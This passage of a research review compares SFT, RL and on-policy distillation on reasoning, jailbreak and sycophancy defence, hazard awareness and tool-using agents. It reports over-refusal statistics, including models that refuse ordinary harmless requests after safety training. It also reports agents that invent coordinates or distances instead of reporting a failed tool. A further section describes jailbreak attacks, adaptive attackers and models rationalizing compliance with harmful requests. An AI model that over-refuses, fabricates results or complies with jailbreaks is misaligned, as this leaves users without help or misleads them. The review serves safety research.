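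An earlier paper by the same group, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), found that scores fell for all five models it covered. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, dropped from 80.0 to 43.3 on the same competition after SFT on its own responses with the doubt suppressed.

Training on the student's own text did not prevent performance from falling. On AIME 2024, GRPO raised R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's score from 54.7 to 56.0, while SDPO with full solutions lowered it by about 40%. Removing the reasoning from the solution shown to the teacher reduced the drop but didn't eliminate it.

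Kim and colleagues tested whether the missing doubt causes the loss of accuracy by running GRPO with a penalty on the ten words. Accuracy fell, though by less than with SDPO. This is good evidence that the words matter, but the experiment can't separate the effect of expressing doubt from the effect of the checking that usually follows. The penalized responses were also shorter, so accuracy may have fallen because the model checked less, not because it sounded more confident.

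The same habit does little harm on familiar problems. With 128 training problems or fewer, SDPO quickly reached high training scores with responses up to eight times shorter, but with 512 it fell behind GRPO. On unseen competition problems, scores dropped most after training on the smallest sets, and even the full set of about 14,000 problems left SDPO below the starting model. This helps explain the good results SDPO's developers reported. Their chemistry questions, for instance, came in only six types, which appeared in both training and testing.

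OPSD may have avoided this problem because its teacher had thinking on and its student had thinking off, so the teacher probably encouraged words like "wait". Shenfeld and colleagues also improved a reasoning model with SDFT. They trained Olmo-3-7B-Think on medical demonstrations without reasoning, and its accuracy rose from 31.2% to 43.7% while its responses shortened only from 4,612 to 4,180 tokens. SFT on the same demonstrations cut accuracy to 23.5% and length to 3,273 tokens. A teacher that sees only the answer still has to work out some of the reasoning, which is consistent with Kim and colleagues' results. But the test questions were also medical, so the results don't show how well the model would do on unfamiliar problems.

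## Jailbreaks, sycophancy and missed hazards

Self-distillation can train safety behaviour as well as problem solving. The teacher needs some advantage over the student, and for jailbreaks this can be a prompt that contains the harmful request without the jailbreak around it. Most chat models refuse the plain request, so they can supply their own training signal for the jailbroken version.

A jailbreak defence should be scored on both its attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, and its over-refusal, which is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. Both are needed because a model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless.

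### Consistency training with SFT

Consistency training teaches a model to respond to a manipulated prompt as it responds to the clean version. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested a form in which the model answers the clean prompt, and ordinary SFT then trains it to give the same answer to the manipulated one. The manipulation is a jailbreak or, in the sycophancy experiments, a user's mistaken opinion.

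The method assumes that the model behaves well on the clean prompt, since otherwise it would learn to be consistently unsafe. The researchers therefore kept only examples where the model refused the clean prompt but complied with the disguised one, leaving 830 to 1,330 examples per model.

On Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, this SFT method cut the jailbreak success rate on one test set from 67.8% to 2.9%. The model also became too cautious, answering only 75.5% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, compared with 88.3% for a gentler method that matches the model's internal activations on the two prompts. But jailbreaks succeeded 38.1% of the time on average across two test sets with the gentler method, compared with 5.7% with SFT. Irpan and colleagues included no harmless lookalikes in training and expect that adding some would reduce the over-refusal.

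They also tested whether the training answers have to come from the model itself. For sycophancy, SFT on answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo generally did worse than SFT on the model's own answers. For jailbreaks the results were mixed, and on one test Gemini 2.5 Flash answered more harmless requests after training on its predecessor's responses than on its own. A recent predecessor may be similar enough that the difference doesn't matter.

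### The on-policy form

In the SFT form, the model writes all its training responses to clean prompts before training starts, so it never trains on the text it produces when a jailbreak is working. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) replaces SFT with on-policy distillation to fix this. The student responds to the manipulated prompt, and a frozen copy of the starting model scores each token as in ordinary on-policy distillation, except that the copy is given the clean prompt.

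Suppose a jailbreak makes the student begin with "Sure" 80% of the time, while the teacher begins with "Sure" 1% of the time when given the plain request. The advantage of "Sure" is then ln(0.01/0.8), or about −4.4. If the student begins with the "I" of "I can't help" 10% of the time and the teacher does so 90%, the advantage of "I" is about +2.2.

Han and colleagues compared the two forms on three tasks, with three open models for each. The third task reverses the roles of the prompts. The student gets an ordinary question with a hidden hazard, and the teacher gets the same question plus the relevant safety fact.

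| Task | Models | Responses per prompt, SFT | Responses per prompt, on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Qwen3-8B, Nemotron-30B, gpt-oss-20b | 1 | 4 |
| Jailbreaks | Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss-20b | 1 | 8, 8 and 3 |
| Missed hazards | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B, gpt-oss-20b | 3 | 3, 1 and 1 |

The response budgets were equal for only one of the nine models, according to the paper's own list of settings, though the paper describes them as comparable. The gap is widest for jailbreaks, because the on-policy student also generates new responses on every pass. With 100 training prompts and 18 passes, the on-policy Qwen3-4B was trained on about 14,400 of its own responses, while the SFT version was trained on 100 fixed responses, repeated five times.

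### Sycophancy

The sycophancy score is the share of multiple-choice questions on which the model picks a wrong answer the user suggested. Averaged over the three models, it was 15.4% before training, 11.2% after SFT and 8.1% after on-policy training. The test used new questions and new ways of stating the user's opinion, but the questions were of the same kind as in training, so the distribution shift was fairly small.

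A model sometimes picks the same wrong answer even when the user gives no opinion. The second number in each cell is the effect of the opinion itself, after subtracting how often this happens.

| Model | Before training | SFT | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16.5% / 10.3 | 12.9% / 6.6 | 8.6% / 2.5 |
| Nemotron-30B | 18.8% / 13.3 | 12.0% / 6.6 | 8.9% / 3.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 10.9% / 5.6 | 8.7% / 3.3 | 6.7% / 1.2 |

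By this measure, SFT removed about 43% of the effect of the user's opinion, and on-policy training removed about 75%. Both methods look weaker in the headline scores because most of the remaining 8.1% is ordinary error.

The models often fail even when they have the knowledge to answer correctly. One question was about what raises the risk of lung cancer, and it included a statement that a leading expert had chosen saturated fat. The SFT version of Qwen3-8B cited the study that supports the correct answer, high-dose beta-carotene supplements, but then gave the expert's answer. The on-policy version cited the same study and answered correctly.

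### Static and adaptive jailbreaks

The static test used 100 harmful requests that were absent from training, each with a fixed jailbreak. For the adaptive test, Han and colleagues trained another language model to attack each defended model separately. The attacking model had up to 40 attempts at each of 83 requests, and an attack counted as successful if any attempt worked. The table gives attack success rates, with the static test first.

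| Model | Before training | SFT | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 31.6% / 95% | 0.0% / 16.9% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.8% / 100% | 4.1% / 12.0% | 0.0% / 1.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 36.2% / 94% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 1.1% / 0.0% |

(The paper is inconsistent about SFT under adaptive attack. Its text puts the losses on the two Qwen3 models at about 12% and 4%, and its abstract, introduction and results imply three different averages. The numbers above come from its per-model table, which includes confidence intervals.)

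The static test barely distinguished the two methods. Under adaptive attack, the SFT versions of the Qwen3 models complied with 14 and 10 of the 83 requests, and the on-policy versions with 0 and 1. The confidence intervals don't overlap for either model. The static test also badly underestimated how vulnerable the untrained models were.

The adaptive attacker was a model with 7 billion weights, and its jailbreaks, like those in training, hid a request inside a role or scenario. Its near-zero success rate doesn't show that the models would resist a stronger attacker or a different class of attack.

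### The cost to other abilities

The tie on gpt-oss-20b is misleading because Han and colleagues report that, after SFT, this model over-refused much more and its scores on ordinary tests collapsed. The table shows how jailbreak training affected scores on graduate-level science, mathematics and instruction following, in that order.

| Model | Before training | SFT | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
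| Qwen3-4B | 40.9 / 89.2 / 84.3 | 39.4 / 87.6 / 45.3 | 43.4 / 88.6 / 68.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.1 / 80.8 / 84.1 | 16.7 / 57.4 / 76.9 | 37.9 / 59.2 / 76.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 62.6 / 90.6 / 74.1 | 3.5 / 6.8 / 10.2 | 57.6 / 88.4 / 62.1 |

The science questions have four options, so a score of 3.5 means that the SFT version of gpt-oss-20b had mostly stopped giving usable answers, which makes its perfect defence worth very little. On-policy training did much less damage to this model, but Qwen3-8B still lost about 19 points in science and 22 in mathematics with it, more than the "minimal" degradation in the paper's title.

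It's hard to know how much of the difference comes from on-policy text. In the jailbreak runs, SFT used a learning rate ten times that of on-policy training, and Piskorz and colleagues found that the learning rate was the main influence on forgetting. SFT also repeated a small set of fixed responses, which likely added to the forgetting, as in Chen and colleagues' Self-SFT runs. In the hazard task, on-policy training used a learning rate ten times that of SFT on two of the models, and neither method damaged those models much.

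### Questions with a hidden hazard

If a parent asks for a snack recipe with whole cherry tomatoes for a 20-month-old, a good answer mentions the choking risk. The models usually have this kind of knowledge but don't bring it up. Training covered medicines, older people, chemicals and cybersecurity, while the test covered animals, children and the outdoors. To pass, the student therefore had to learn a general habit of looking for hazards rather than repeat warnings from training.

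For each of nine thresholds, the score takes the share of safety facts for which the model passes at least that proportion of the prompts, and then averages the nine shares. Six of the thresholds are above 80%, so the score mostly rewards reliability. A fact that the model handles correctly on 90% of prompts meets only four of the nine thresholds.

On-policy training beat SFT on two models and matched it on the third. A refusal also counts as a pass, so the researchers checked the models on harmless questions about the same topics. Qwen3-4B and gpt-oss-20b did no worse on these questions than before on-policy training, but Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 0.89 to 0.81, so some of its apparent awareness of hazards may be reluctance to answer.

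### On-policy training at the same learning rate

*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a better-controlled comparison. The SFT and on-policy runs used the same source of prompts, learning rate, batch size and number of passes. The teacher was a frozen copy of the model with an extra instruction that encouraged it to refuse harmful prompts and be helpful on harmless ones. For SFT, the model wrote its responses to harmful prompts under a similar refusal instruction, and a filter removed the unsafe responses.

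On-policy training gave a better trade-off between safety and reasoning across five reasoning models. The gains were largest for small models (8.85 points for R1-Distill-1.5B and 5.49 for Qwen3-0.6B), and the advantage persisted under adaptive jailbreaks. Different learning rates therefore probably don't fully explain Han and colleagues' results.

A possible reason is that the opening words of a response mostly determine whether the model complies. Fu and colleagues found that, on harmful requests, disagreement between the teacher and the untrained model peaked in the first 10 tokens and faded after about 30. SFT weights every token equally, so only a small part of its loss on a long response comes from those opening words, while on-policy distillation produces large updates only where the two models disagree.

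How well the method works depends on the instruction given to the teacher. The researchers measured how often each candidate instruction turned an unsafe response into a safe one. For the instructions they used in training, this rate ranged from 9% to 78%, and instructions with higher rates produced safer students in all three models. They tried only three instructions per model, so a perfect ordering in any one model would occur by chance one time in six, but the same ordering in all three is more convincing. Neither they nor Han and colleagues had an RL baseline.

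### SFT against RL for refusals

OpenAI's deliberative alignment (2024) used written guidelines and RL to teach models to reason about safety, but the company didn't disclose the details. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) built an open recipe and compared it with SFT at matched compute. They briefly trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with SFT on reasoning by DeepSeek R1, then trained that checkpoint further in different ways on the same 2,000 prompts. The SFT run used eight R1 responses per prompt, while the RL run used GRPO with eight of the model's own.

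The reward design was critical. When the researchers trained only on harmful prompts and rewarded only harmlessness, the reward soon reached its maximum, because even an apology or a blank response is harmless. The responses became very short, and the model refused harmless requests too. The researchers fixed this by mixing in harmless and ambiguous prompts with a separate reward for helpfulness.

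The researchers then varied the share of harmful prompts from 10% to 90% and plotted safety against over-refusal. Safety was the average over two white-box attacks, which use the model's internals, and two black-box attacks, which don't. Three of the four adapted to the model under test. RL with reasoning had the best trade-off. Changing the share of harmful prompts hardly affected safety for SFT, but for RL it let the researchers choose how cautious to make the model.

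SFT may have done worse partly because of its demonstrations. A model trained on R1's responses can learn only as much caution as R1 shows, while the reward in RL measured harmlessness directly. But direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse fixed responses, also did worse than RL, even though the researchers used the same reward to rank R1's responses for it. This suggests that RL did better partly because it trains on the model's own attempts.

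The type of attack matters as well. The table compares the two models trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts.

| | RL | SFT |
|---|---|---|
| White-box attack: responses with intact reasoning | 68.7% | 91.9% |
| White-box attack: safe when the reasoning is intact | 92.8% | 82.7% |
| White-box attack: safe when it isn't | 83.8% | 78.9% |
| Black-box attack: safe when the reasoning is intact | 94.5% | 73.0% |

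The white-box attack disrupted the RL model's reasoning more often than the SFT model's, but the RL model still gave safe responses about 90% of the time overall, compared with about 82% for the SFT model. RL's lead was larger under the black-box attack. The full trade-off plot is a fairer comparison because the two models may have differed in how readily they refuse. RL also led on that plot under both attacks.

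RL without reasoning had more mixed results. It beat SFT with reasoning on average and against the black-box attack, but did worse against the white-box attack. So even for one small model, RL was not always more robust.

Kim and colleagues also found that heavier SFT before RL led to a worse final trade-off, because it made the model's responses less varied and so left fewer distinct responses for RL to reinforce. Chu and colleagues found a more extreme version of this problem in navigation.

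### RL on the model's own confidence

A safety reward usually requires human labels or another model. *Safety Instincts* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tests a reward that requires neither. The paper reports that chat models predict tokens with more certainty when refusing a harmful request than when fulfilling it. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average entropy per token was 0.48 in safe responses and 1.16 in harmful ones, and three other models showed gaps in the same direction. The researchers therefore ran GRPO on 15,000 unlabelled prompts, using the negative of each response's average entropy as the reward.

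The table shows the share of attacks that each model withstood, averaged over 20 types of static jailbreak.

| Model | Before training | SFT | DPO | RL with a reward model | RL on confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.3 | 88.3 | 98.2 | 87.8 | 99.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95.6 | 86.1 | 98.1 | 96.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84.7 | 87.9 | 97.5 | 93.0 | 98.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.8 | 86.6 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 99.9 |

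RL with an ordinary reward model beat SFT on three of the four models and did slightly worse on the fourth. DPO beat that version of RL on all four, so the choice of training signal mattered at least as much as whether the method was RL. SFT also harmed other abilities the most, cutting Qwen2.5-7B's mathematics score from 77.6 to 31.8, while the score after RL on confidence was 78.6.

Under three adaptive attacks, the SFT models withstood between 46% and 70% of attempts. RL on confidence did much better, but the Qwen models' defence rate fell as low as 71% against one search-based attack, below the rate of at least 89% reported in the paper's abstract for static and adaptive attacks.

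One weakness of the reward is that it scores confident refusals equally, whether the question is harmful or harmless. Shen and colleagues saw models begin to refuse ordinary questions late in training, and the team recommends stopping earlier or using a stronger KL penalty. Their main results include no test of over-refusal, so a defence rate of 99.9% is hard to judge. The method also needs a model that already refuses with confidence. When they reversed the reward, Llama-3.1-8B's defence rate fell from 84.3% to 72.1%, which supports their claim that the signal comes from earlier safety training.

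### Harmless training data can weaken refusals

SFT can make a model less safe even when the training data contains no harmful examples. This happened to Llama-2 after SFT on school mathematics in Yang, Pang and colleagues' rewriting experiment. Ren and colleagues found a more specific failure, which they call self-rationalization, where the model makes up an excuse in its reasoning for complying with a harmful request. This was rare in the base model, more common after SFT on solutions without long reasoning, and much more common after SFT on long mathematical reasoning.

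In the long-reasoning run, attacks succeeded more often at checkpoints where self-rationalization was more frequent. Other effects of training could produce this correlation, but it did not appear in the run without long reasoning, which makes it more plausible that self-rationalization helps attacks succeed.

Better demonstrations can fix some of SFT's safety weaknesses, as they did in the card game. In *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained models to take on a described safe character, using answers to psychological questionnaires and a limited number of jailbreak prompts. These models resisted unfamiliar kinds of jailbreak better than models trained with standard SFT, and refused fewer harmless requests.

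### All three methods on the same prompts

*EOPSA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested SFT, RL and on-policy self-distillation on one collection of harmful prompts. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of safe responses to harmful prompts and the second is the percentage of harmless prompts refused.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | R1-Distill-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4 / 0.2 | 71.4 / 1.2 | 45.2 / 1.4 |
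| SFT on other models' responses | 88.3 / 22.8 | 92.8 / 13.2 | 92.0 / 29.2 |
| SFT on the model's own responses | 79.5 / 2.6 | 93.0 / 2.8 | 70.4 / 4.2 |
| GRPO | 83.7 / 13.4 | 95.1 / 7.4 | 85.4 / 8.2 |
| Basic on-policy self-distillation | 83.5 / 6.8 | 94.2 / 4.0 | 75.6 / 5.4 |
| Fu and colleagues' version | 88.7 / 10.6 | 96.7 / 6.4 | 93.4 / 12.6 |
| Liu and colleagues' version | 91.2 / 6.2 | 98.1 / 6.2 | 96.1 / 14.6 |

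RL had no general advantage in safety here. SFT on other models' responses was safer than GRPO on two of the three models, but it refused far more harmless requests on all three. SFT on the model's own responses rarely refused harmless requests but was less safe than GRPO.

The recovered share therefore depends on which kind of SFT is the baseline. With SFT on the model's own responses, basic on-policy self-distillation recovers 96%, 55% and 35% of GRPO's lead in safety on the three models. With SFT on other models' responses, GRPO leads only on Qwen3-4B, where self-distillation recovers 60% of the lead. These figures exclude over-refusal, on which basic self-distillation did better than GRPO every time. On the two Qwen3 models, it came within a point of GRPO's safety with about half the over-refusal.

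The best version addresses a weakness that also affects mathematics. Once a student has written a long stretch of unsafe text, the teacher is much less likely to steer it back to a refusal. Liu and colleagues kept responses short until the teacher could handle longer ones. They also trained only on tokens related to the decision to refuse, about 7 per response instead of more than 600. On Qwen3-1.7B, selecting tokens accounted for more of the improvement than limiting length.

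The ranking of the methods is less certain than it appears in the table. Liu and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves, and two of these, Fu and colleagues' version and SFT on the model's own responses, used about 20 times as much data as the winning method. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) compares several kinds of SFT with GRPO and with a combination of the two, but its baselines don't include on-policy distillation.

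Liu and colleagues used only static harmful prompts in their comparison, and no published study seems to test all three methods against an adaptive attacker. Han and colleagues' SFT and on-policy models performed almost identically on static jailbreaks but clearly differed under adaptive attack, so a lead of a few points in the table could easily disappear or reverse.

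## Tool-using agents in unfamiliar environments

A jailbreak test usually scores a single response. A tool-using agent repeatedly calls a tool, receives the result (an observation), and uses it to choose the next call. Suppose an agent has a place's phone number and needs its coordinates. It looks up the place's name, then gives the name to a map tool. If the first lookup returns the wrong name, the map tool returns the wrong coordinates, and its output doesn't reveal the mistake. Errors compound in long responses too, but a bad tool call also adds misleading outside text to the agent's state.

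Agents are also a harder test because tools, observations and goals can all change at once. An agent that moves from a shopping site to a household simulator must use new actions, interpret new kinds of feedback and work out when the new task is finished.

### Changing one part of an environment at a time

In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv and colleagues compared SFT and RL in a simulated map service. Its 12 tools look up coordinates, phone numbers, districts and ticket prices for places in Beijing. Random strings replace the real names and numbers so that the model can't answer from memory. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 6,050 tasks of one to six steps and tested it on 880 others. For SFT, they used error-free sequences of tool calls. For RL, they used GRPO and rewarded the model mostly for correct answers.

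The changes fall into four tiers. Perception covers the wording of the request and the tools' names, descriptions and call format. Interaction covers what the tools return, reasoning covers what the tools do and the order the agent must use them in, and internalization covers unsolvable tasks and a new subject area. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved. Where a test changes one tool at a time, the score is an average over the tools.

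| Tier | Change | Before training | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | None | 29.3 | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Perception | Rephrased request | 20.9 | 78.3 | 74.8 |
| Perception | Request padded with irrelevant text | 14.0 | 75.2 | 61.0 |
| Perception | Synonym for the tool's name | 27.2 | 78.5 | 90.3 |
| Perception | Random tool name | 22.4 | 65.2 | 86.0 |
| Perception | Misleading tool name | 20.8 | 49.8 | 68.7 |
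| Interaction | Tool returns an error | 22.2 | 55.3 | 67.7 |
| Interaction | Tool returns nothing | 19.8 | 55.2 | 62.5 |
| Interaction | Tool tells the agent to use another tool | 23.1 | 57.3 | 89.1 |
| Reasoning | New ticket discount | 29.2 | 72.7 | 92.4 |
| Reasoning | Reversed order of tools | 20.2 | 39.7 | 43.6 |
| Internalization | Medical services instead of places | 26.8 | 59.2 | 87.8 |

RL leads by 9 points even when nothing has changed, so only a larger lead after a change suggests better robustness. Its lead grows most when a tool redirects the agent and when the subject changes to medicine. The scores appear to cover all 880 tasks, including those that never need the changed tool, so both methods probably fail more often on the affected tasks than the table shows.

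RL does worse than SFT when the request itself changes, for example by 14 points when irrelevant text surrounds the request. Both methods do poorly when the tools must be called in reverse order. In training, for instance, the agent uses a place's name to find its coordinates and the coordinates to find its phone number, while in the test it must start from the phone number and work back to the name. With each method, accuracy on this test falls to about 48% of its usual level, and both models often call the tools in the training order even though the tool descriptions give the new one.

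The SFT and RL models also often fail to report that a task is impossible. When a necessary tool failed and there was no substitute, the untrained model refused to answer 12.2% of the time and the SFT models at most 0.3%. The RL model identified the failure more often but still tended to invent an answer. In one transcript, it acknowledged that the distance tool was unavailable and then assumed a distance of 10,000 meters. Every training task had a solution, so RL never rewarded a refusal.

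### What happens when a tool gets a new name

In one test, Lv and colleagues rename a map tool from "search_map_coordinates" to "search_for_map_coordinates" and leave its description unchanged. The prompt lists the new name, so the agent only has to copy it.

In a sample transcript, a user asks for the distance between a point and a named place. The SFT model calls the coordinate lookup tool by its old name and gets an error. It then makes up coordinates for the place and passes them to the distance tool. In another transcript, a user asks for a place's location, and the RL model calls the lookup tool by its new name and gets the right coordinates.

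The SFT transcript is not typical. With this tool renamed, the SFT model still solved 81.6% of tasks, compared with 82.3% normally, and only 0.4% of its calls were invalid. A similar change to the ticket-price tool, from "get_adult_cost_by_name" to "get_1_adult_cost_by_name", reduced the SFT model's accuracy to 66.9% and raised its rate of invalid calls from about 0.5% to 17.3%. With the same change, the RL model solved 90.9% of tasks. About 10% of its calls were invalid, as they were with the usual name, so it could evidently recover from these errors.

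In two harder tests, the agent can't rely on a tool's familiar name. The random-name test gives the tool a random name. The misleading-name test keeps the familiar name, but the description forbids the old use, so the agent has to choose a tool with a new name instead. The table shows results for both methods during training. The second number in each pair is the percentage of invalid calls in the random-name test, and the percentage of calls to the forbidden tool in the misleading-name test.

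| Training steps | Usual names | Random name | Misleading name |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3 | 22.4 / 19.2 | 20.8 / 3.7 |
| SFT, 200 | 65.6 | 48.6 / 12.3 | 34.7 / 24.2 |
| SFT, 400 | 80.8 | 58.2 / 10.6 | 47.1 / 18.6 |
| SFT, 800 | 82.3 | 65.2 / 7.3 | 49.8 / 17.7 |
| RL, 40 | 54.0 | 52.8 / 11.9 | 48.2 / 3.1 |
| RL, 160 | 81.8 | 74.7 / 7.3 | 66.0 / 4.0 |
| RL, 280 | 91.4 | 86.0 / 5.4 | 68.7 / 3.8 |

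The fairest comparison is between SFT at 800 steps and RL at 160, because they do about equally well with the usual names. RL leads by about 10 points with a random name and 16 with a misleading one, so RL's greater robustness isn't just a result of learning the task better.

### Whether RL teaches the model to read descriptions

Lv and colleagues conclude that SFT teaches the model to choose tools by their names, while RL teaches it to use their descriptions. They argue that RL does this by penalizing wrong calls, which forces the model to rely on what each tool does. Their results support the claim about SFT fairly well. After SFT, the model called the forbidden tool several times as often as before, as we would expect if it had learned to choose by name.

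RL seems to have preserved an existing habit of checking tool descriptions instead of teaching a new one, since the untrained model made 3.7% of its calls to the forbidden tool and the RL model 3.8%. RL also had no obvious way to teach the habit, because names and descriptions always agreed during training and a model that went only by names would have earned the same reward. RL seems to have preserved redirection too. On a scale where 1 means that the agent changes course immediately after a failure, the untrained model scored 0.90, the RL model 0.99 and the SFT model 0.21.

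Reliance on names also doesn't explain all of the RL model's errors. When the coordinates tool had a misleading name, the model's accuracy fell by 18 points, even though only 0.14% of its calls went to the forbidden tool. The SFT model sometimes used a changed description. When the ticket discount changed, it wrote the correct calculation, 18.8 / 0.1, but answered 94, with the correct 188 in parentheses.

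RL gradually lost robustness with longer training, while most of SFT's loss came early. With a misleading name, the share of its usual-name accuracy that the RL model retained fell from 89% at step 40 to 75% at step 280. For the SFT model, this share rose from 53% at step 200 to 61% at step 800. SFT's learning rate was 30 times RL's, which may account for some of its early loss.

Lv and colleagues fixed most of these failures by making 30% of the SFT data more varied. They rewrote tool names and descriptions, inserted error messages that the agent had to deal with, and added unsolvable tasks. When the ticket-price tool had a misleading name, the relative loss of accuracy fell from 50.4% to 4.1%. Rewriting names and descriptions alone reduced it to 14.9%. The model also refused 99.6% of the unsolvable tasks. The evidence for redirection is weaker, because the new training data included redirection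 messages much like those in the test. Varied prompts had a similar effect in Lin and colleagues' Sokoban experiment.

The researchers also replaced the simulated distance tool with a real driving-distance service and trained both models again. The same weaknesses appeared, so they don't come only from the simulation.

### RL in five different environments

The medical test in the map service is a smaller change than it sounds, because each medical tool corresponds to one of the original tools and an agent can follow the same steps with new labels. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) moved agents between environments with much less in common: WebShop (online shopping), SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (making items in a Minecraft-like game), ALFWorld (household tasks) and BabyAI (moving around a grid). It trained Qwen2.5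 models with 3 and 7 billion weights in one environment at a time, using GRPO with eight attempts per task.

The first experiments tested transfer to harder tasks in the same environment. Training only on easy tasks raised the 7B model's score on hard tasks from 17.4 to 77.5 in WebShop and from 21.4 to 89.7 in ALFWorld. In these two environments and BabyAI, training on easy tasks gave 93% to 94% of the improvement from training on hard tasks, compared with 76% in TextCraft and 64% in SearchQA.

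A task counted as hard if the untrained 7B model usually did badly on it. Some tasks may therefore have been hard only because the model didn't know how the environment worked, and it could learn that just as well from easy tasks. After training on easy BabyAI tasks, for example, the 3B model needed 4.2 turns per task, down from 10.8.

Transfer to new environments was much weaker. The table gives the 7B model's change in score, in points, after training in each environment.

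| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | +14.9 | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | +47.3 | +4.9 | +11.0 |
| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | +65.4 | +5.9 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | +21.8 |

The model gained an average of 41.5 points in the environment it trained in and 3.4 in the others (3.3 for the 3B model). Its score fell in five of the 20 transfers. Much of the 3.4-point gain comes from BabyAI, where the model improved after training in any of the other environments. Without BabyAI as a test, the average gain in a new environment is less than 2 points.

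The best transfer was from SearchQA to WebShop, perhaps because both environments require the agent to choose good search terms. The untrained agent pasted the whole shopping request into the search bar, whereas the agent trained on SearchQA searched for the important details.

The largest loss came after training in BabyAI, which lowered the WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI is the only one of the five environments that lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the agent came to depend on this list. That can't be the full explanation, because the same training raised the 3B model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4. The smaller model's score fell in ALFWorld instead, from 13.2 to 4.5.

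RL was better at preserving skills it had already trained. An agent trained in WebShop and then in TextCraft scored 82.5 in TextCraft, slightly more than an agent trained only in TextCraft, and its WebShop score fell only from 86.5 to 86.3. Training agents in all five environments one after another gave results comparable to training on a mixture, although the agents showed some forgetting in ALFWorld and SearchQA.

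These test environments were unseen in training, so the study is a stronger test of generalization than the map service. Its results show that RL's gains are mostly limited to the environments it was trained on. But Xi and colleagues included no SFT or distillation baseline, so the study doesn't show whether another method would transfer better or worse.

### Which parts of an agent's history the student should write

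None of the three distillation studies below compares SFT, RL and OPD in an environment absent from training, so they can't be used to calculate a recovered share for unfamiliar environments. They help explain why OPD is harder to use on agent tasks than on single-response tasks.

An agent's state consists of its earlier calls and observations, plus the beginning of its current action. Either the teacher or the student can produce each part. *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (Gao, Zou and Marttinen, 2026) tested all four combinations with self-distillation. In every case, the training signal came from the teacher, a frozen copy of the starting model that was given written guidance on how to approach the tasks. Three models were trained in each of four environments (ALFWorld, WebShop, an office simulator and a question-answering test with tools). The table gives the average percentage of tasks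 solved.

| History by | Current action by | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Ministral-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 17.0 | 19.8 | 18.0 |
| Teacher | Teacher | 73.1 | 77.0 | 74.8 |
| Student | Teacher | 75.2 | 79.2 | 76.9 |
| Teacher | Student | 72.5 | 76.9 | 74.5 |
| Student | Student | 65.0 | 71.4 | 70.1 |

Training on teacher actions that follow student histories worked best in 10 of the 12 model-environment pairs, and fully on-policy training worked worst in all 12. This combination is close to DAgger, which also trains the learner on an expert's choices in situations the learner reached.

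Gao and colleagues traced the difference to uncorrected earlier mistakes, which appeared in more than 80% of the student histories they sampled and less than 20% of the teacher histories. Student histories therefore give the teacher many more chances to demonstrate a recovery. But the teacher is more reliable when it writes the whole action itself. For Qwen3-8B, the teacher's next step was appropriate 80% of the time when it did so, and 56% of the time when it had to continue from the student's reasoning and half of the student's tool call.

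Fully on-policy text was still useful as part of a mixture. For Qwen3-14B, an equal mix of all four combinations scored 0.5 to 3.3 points higher than the best single combination. Using more of the teacher's text early in training and more of the student's text later improved the results further.

Fully on-policy training may have done poorly partly because the researchers collected new student text only once per round. Each round had 16 to 96 updates, so many updates used text from an outdated student. Song and Zheng would not call this strictly on-policy. The tests used new tasks in the same four environments, and the study had no RL baseline. The combination in which the teacher wrote all the text is the closest to SFT, although it also used the teacher's probabilities.

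### Giving less weight to the teacher after a bad call

*SOD* (Zhong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a method for step-wise on-policy distillation, addressed the same problem by changing the weight of the teacher's signal. The students were Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters that solved problems using a Python interpreter. After a faulty call to the interpreter, the gap between student and teacher can widen abruptly. The teacher's predictions also become less certain, which makes its scores less reliable.

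The method divides a rollout into steps, with a tool call at the end of each step except the last. For step k, dₖ is the average absolute difference between the two models' log-probabilities for the student's tokens. Apart from a small constant, the formula for the weight simplifies to

wₖ = min(d₁/dₖ, 1 + δ)

where δ limits how far the weight can rise above 1. If the gap is 0.2 in the first step and 0.8 after a bad call, the teacher's signal gets a weight of 0.25. If the student recovers and the gap narrows to 0.4, the weight rises to 0.5.

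The teacher was a 4B model trained with RL. The table gives averages over two mathematics competitions, a science test and a coding test.

| Training | 0.6B student | 1.7B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.2 | 17.1 |
| SFT | 9.0 | 25.9 |
| GRPO | 11.3 | 25.4 |
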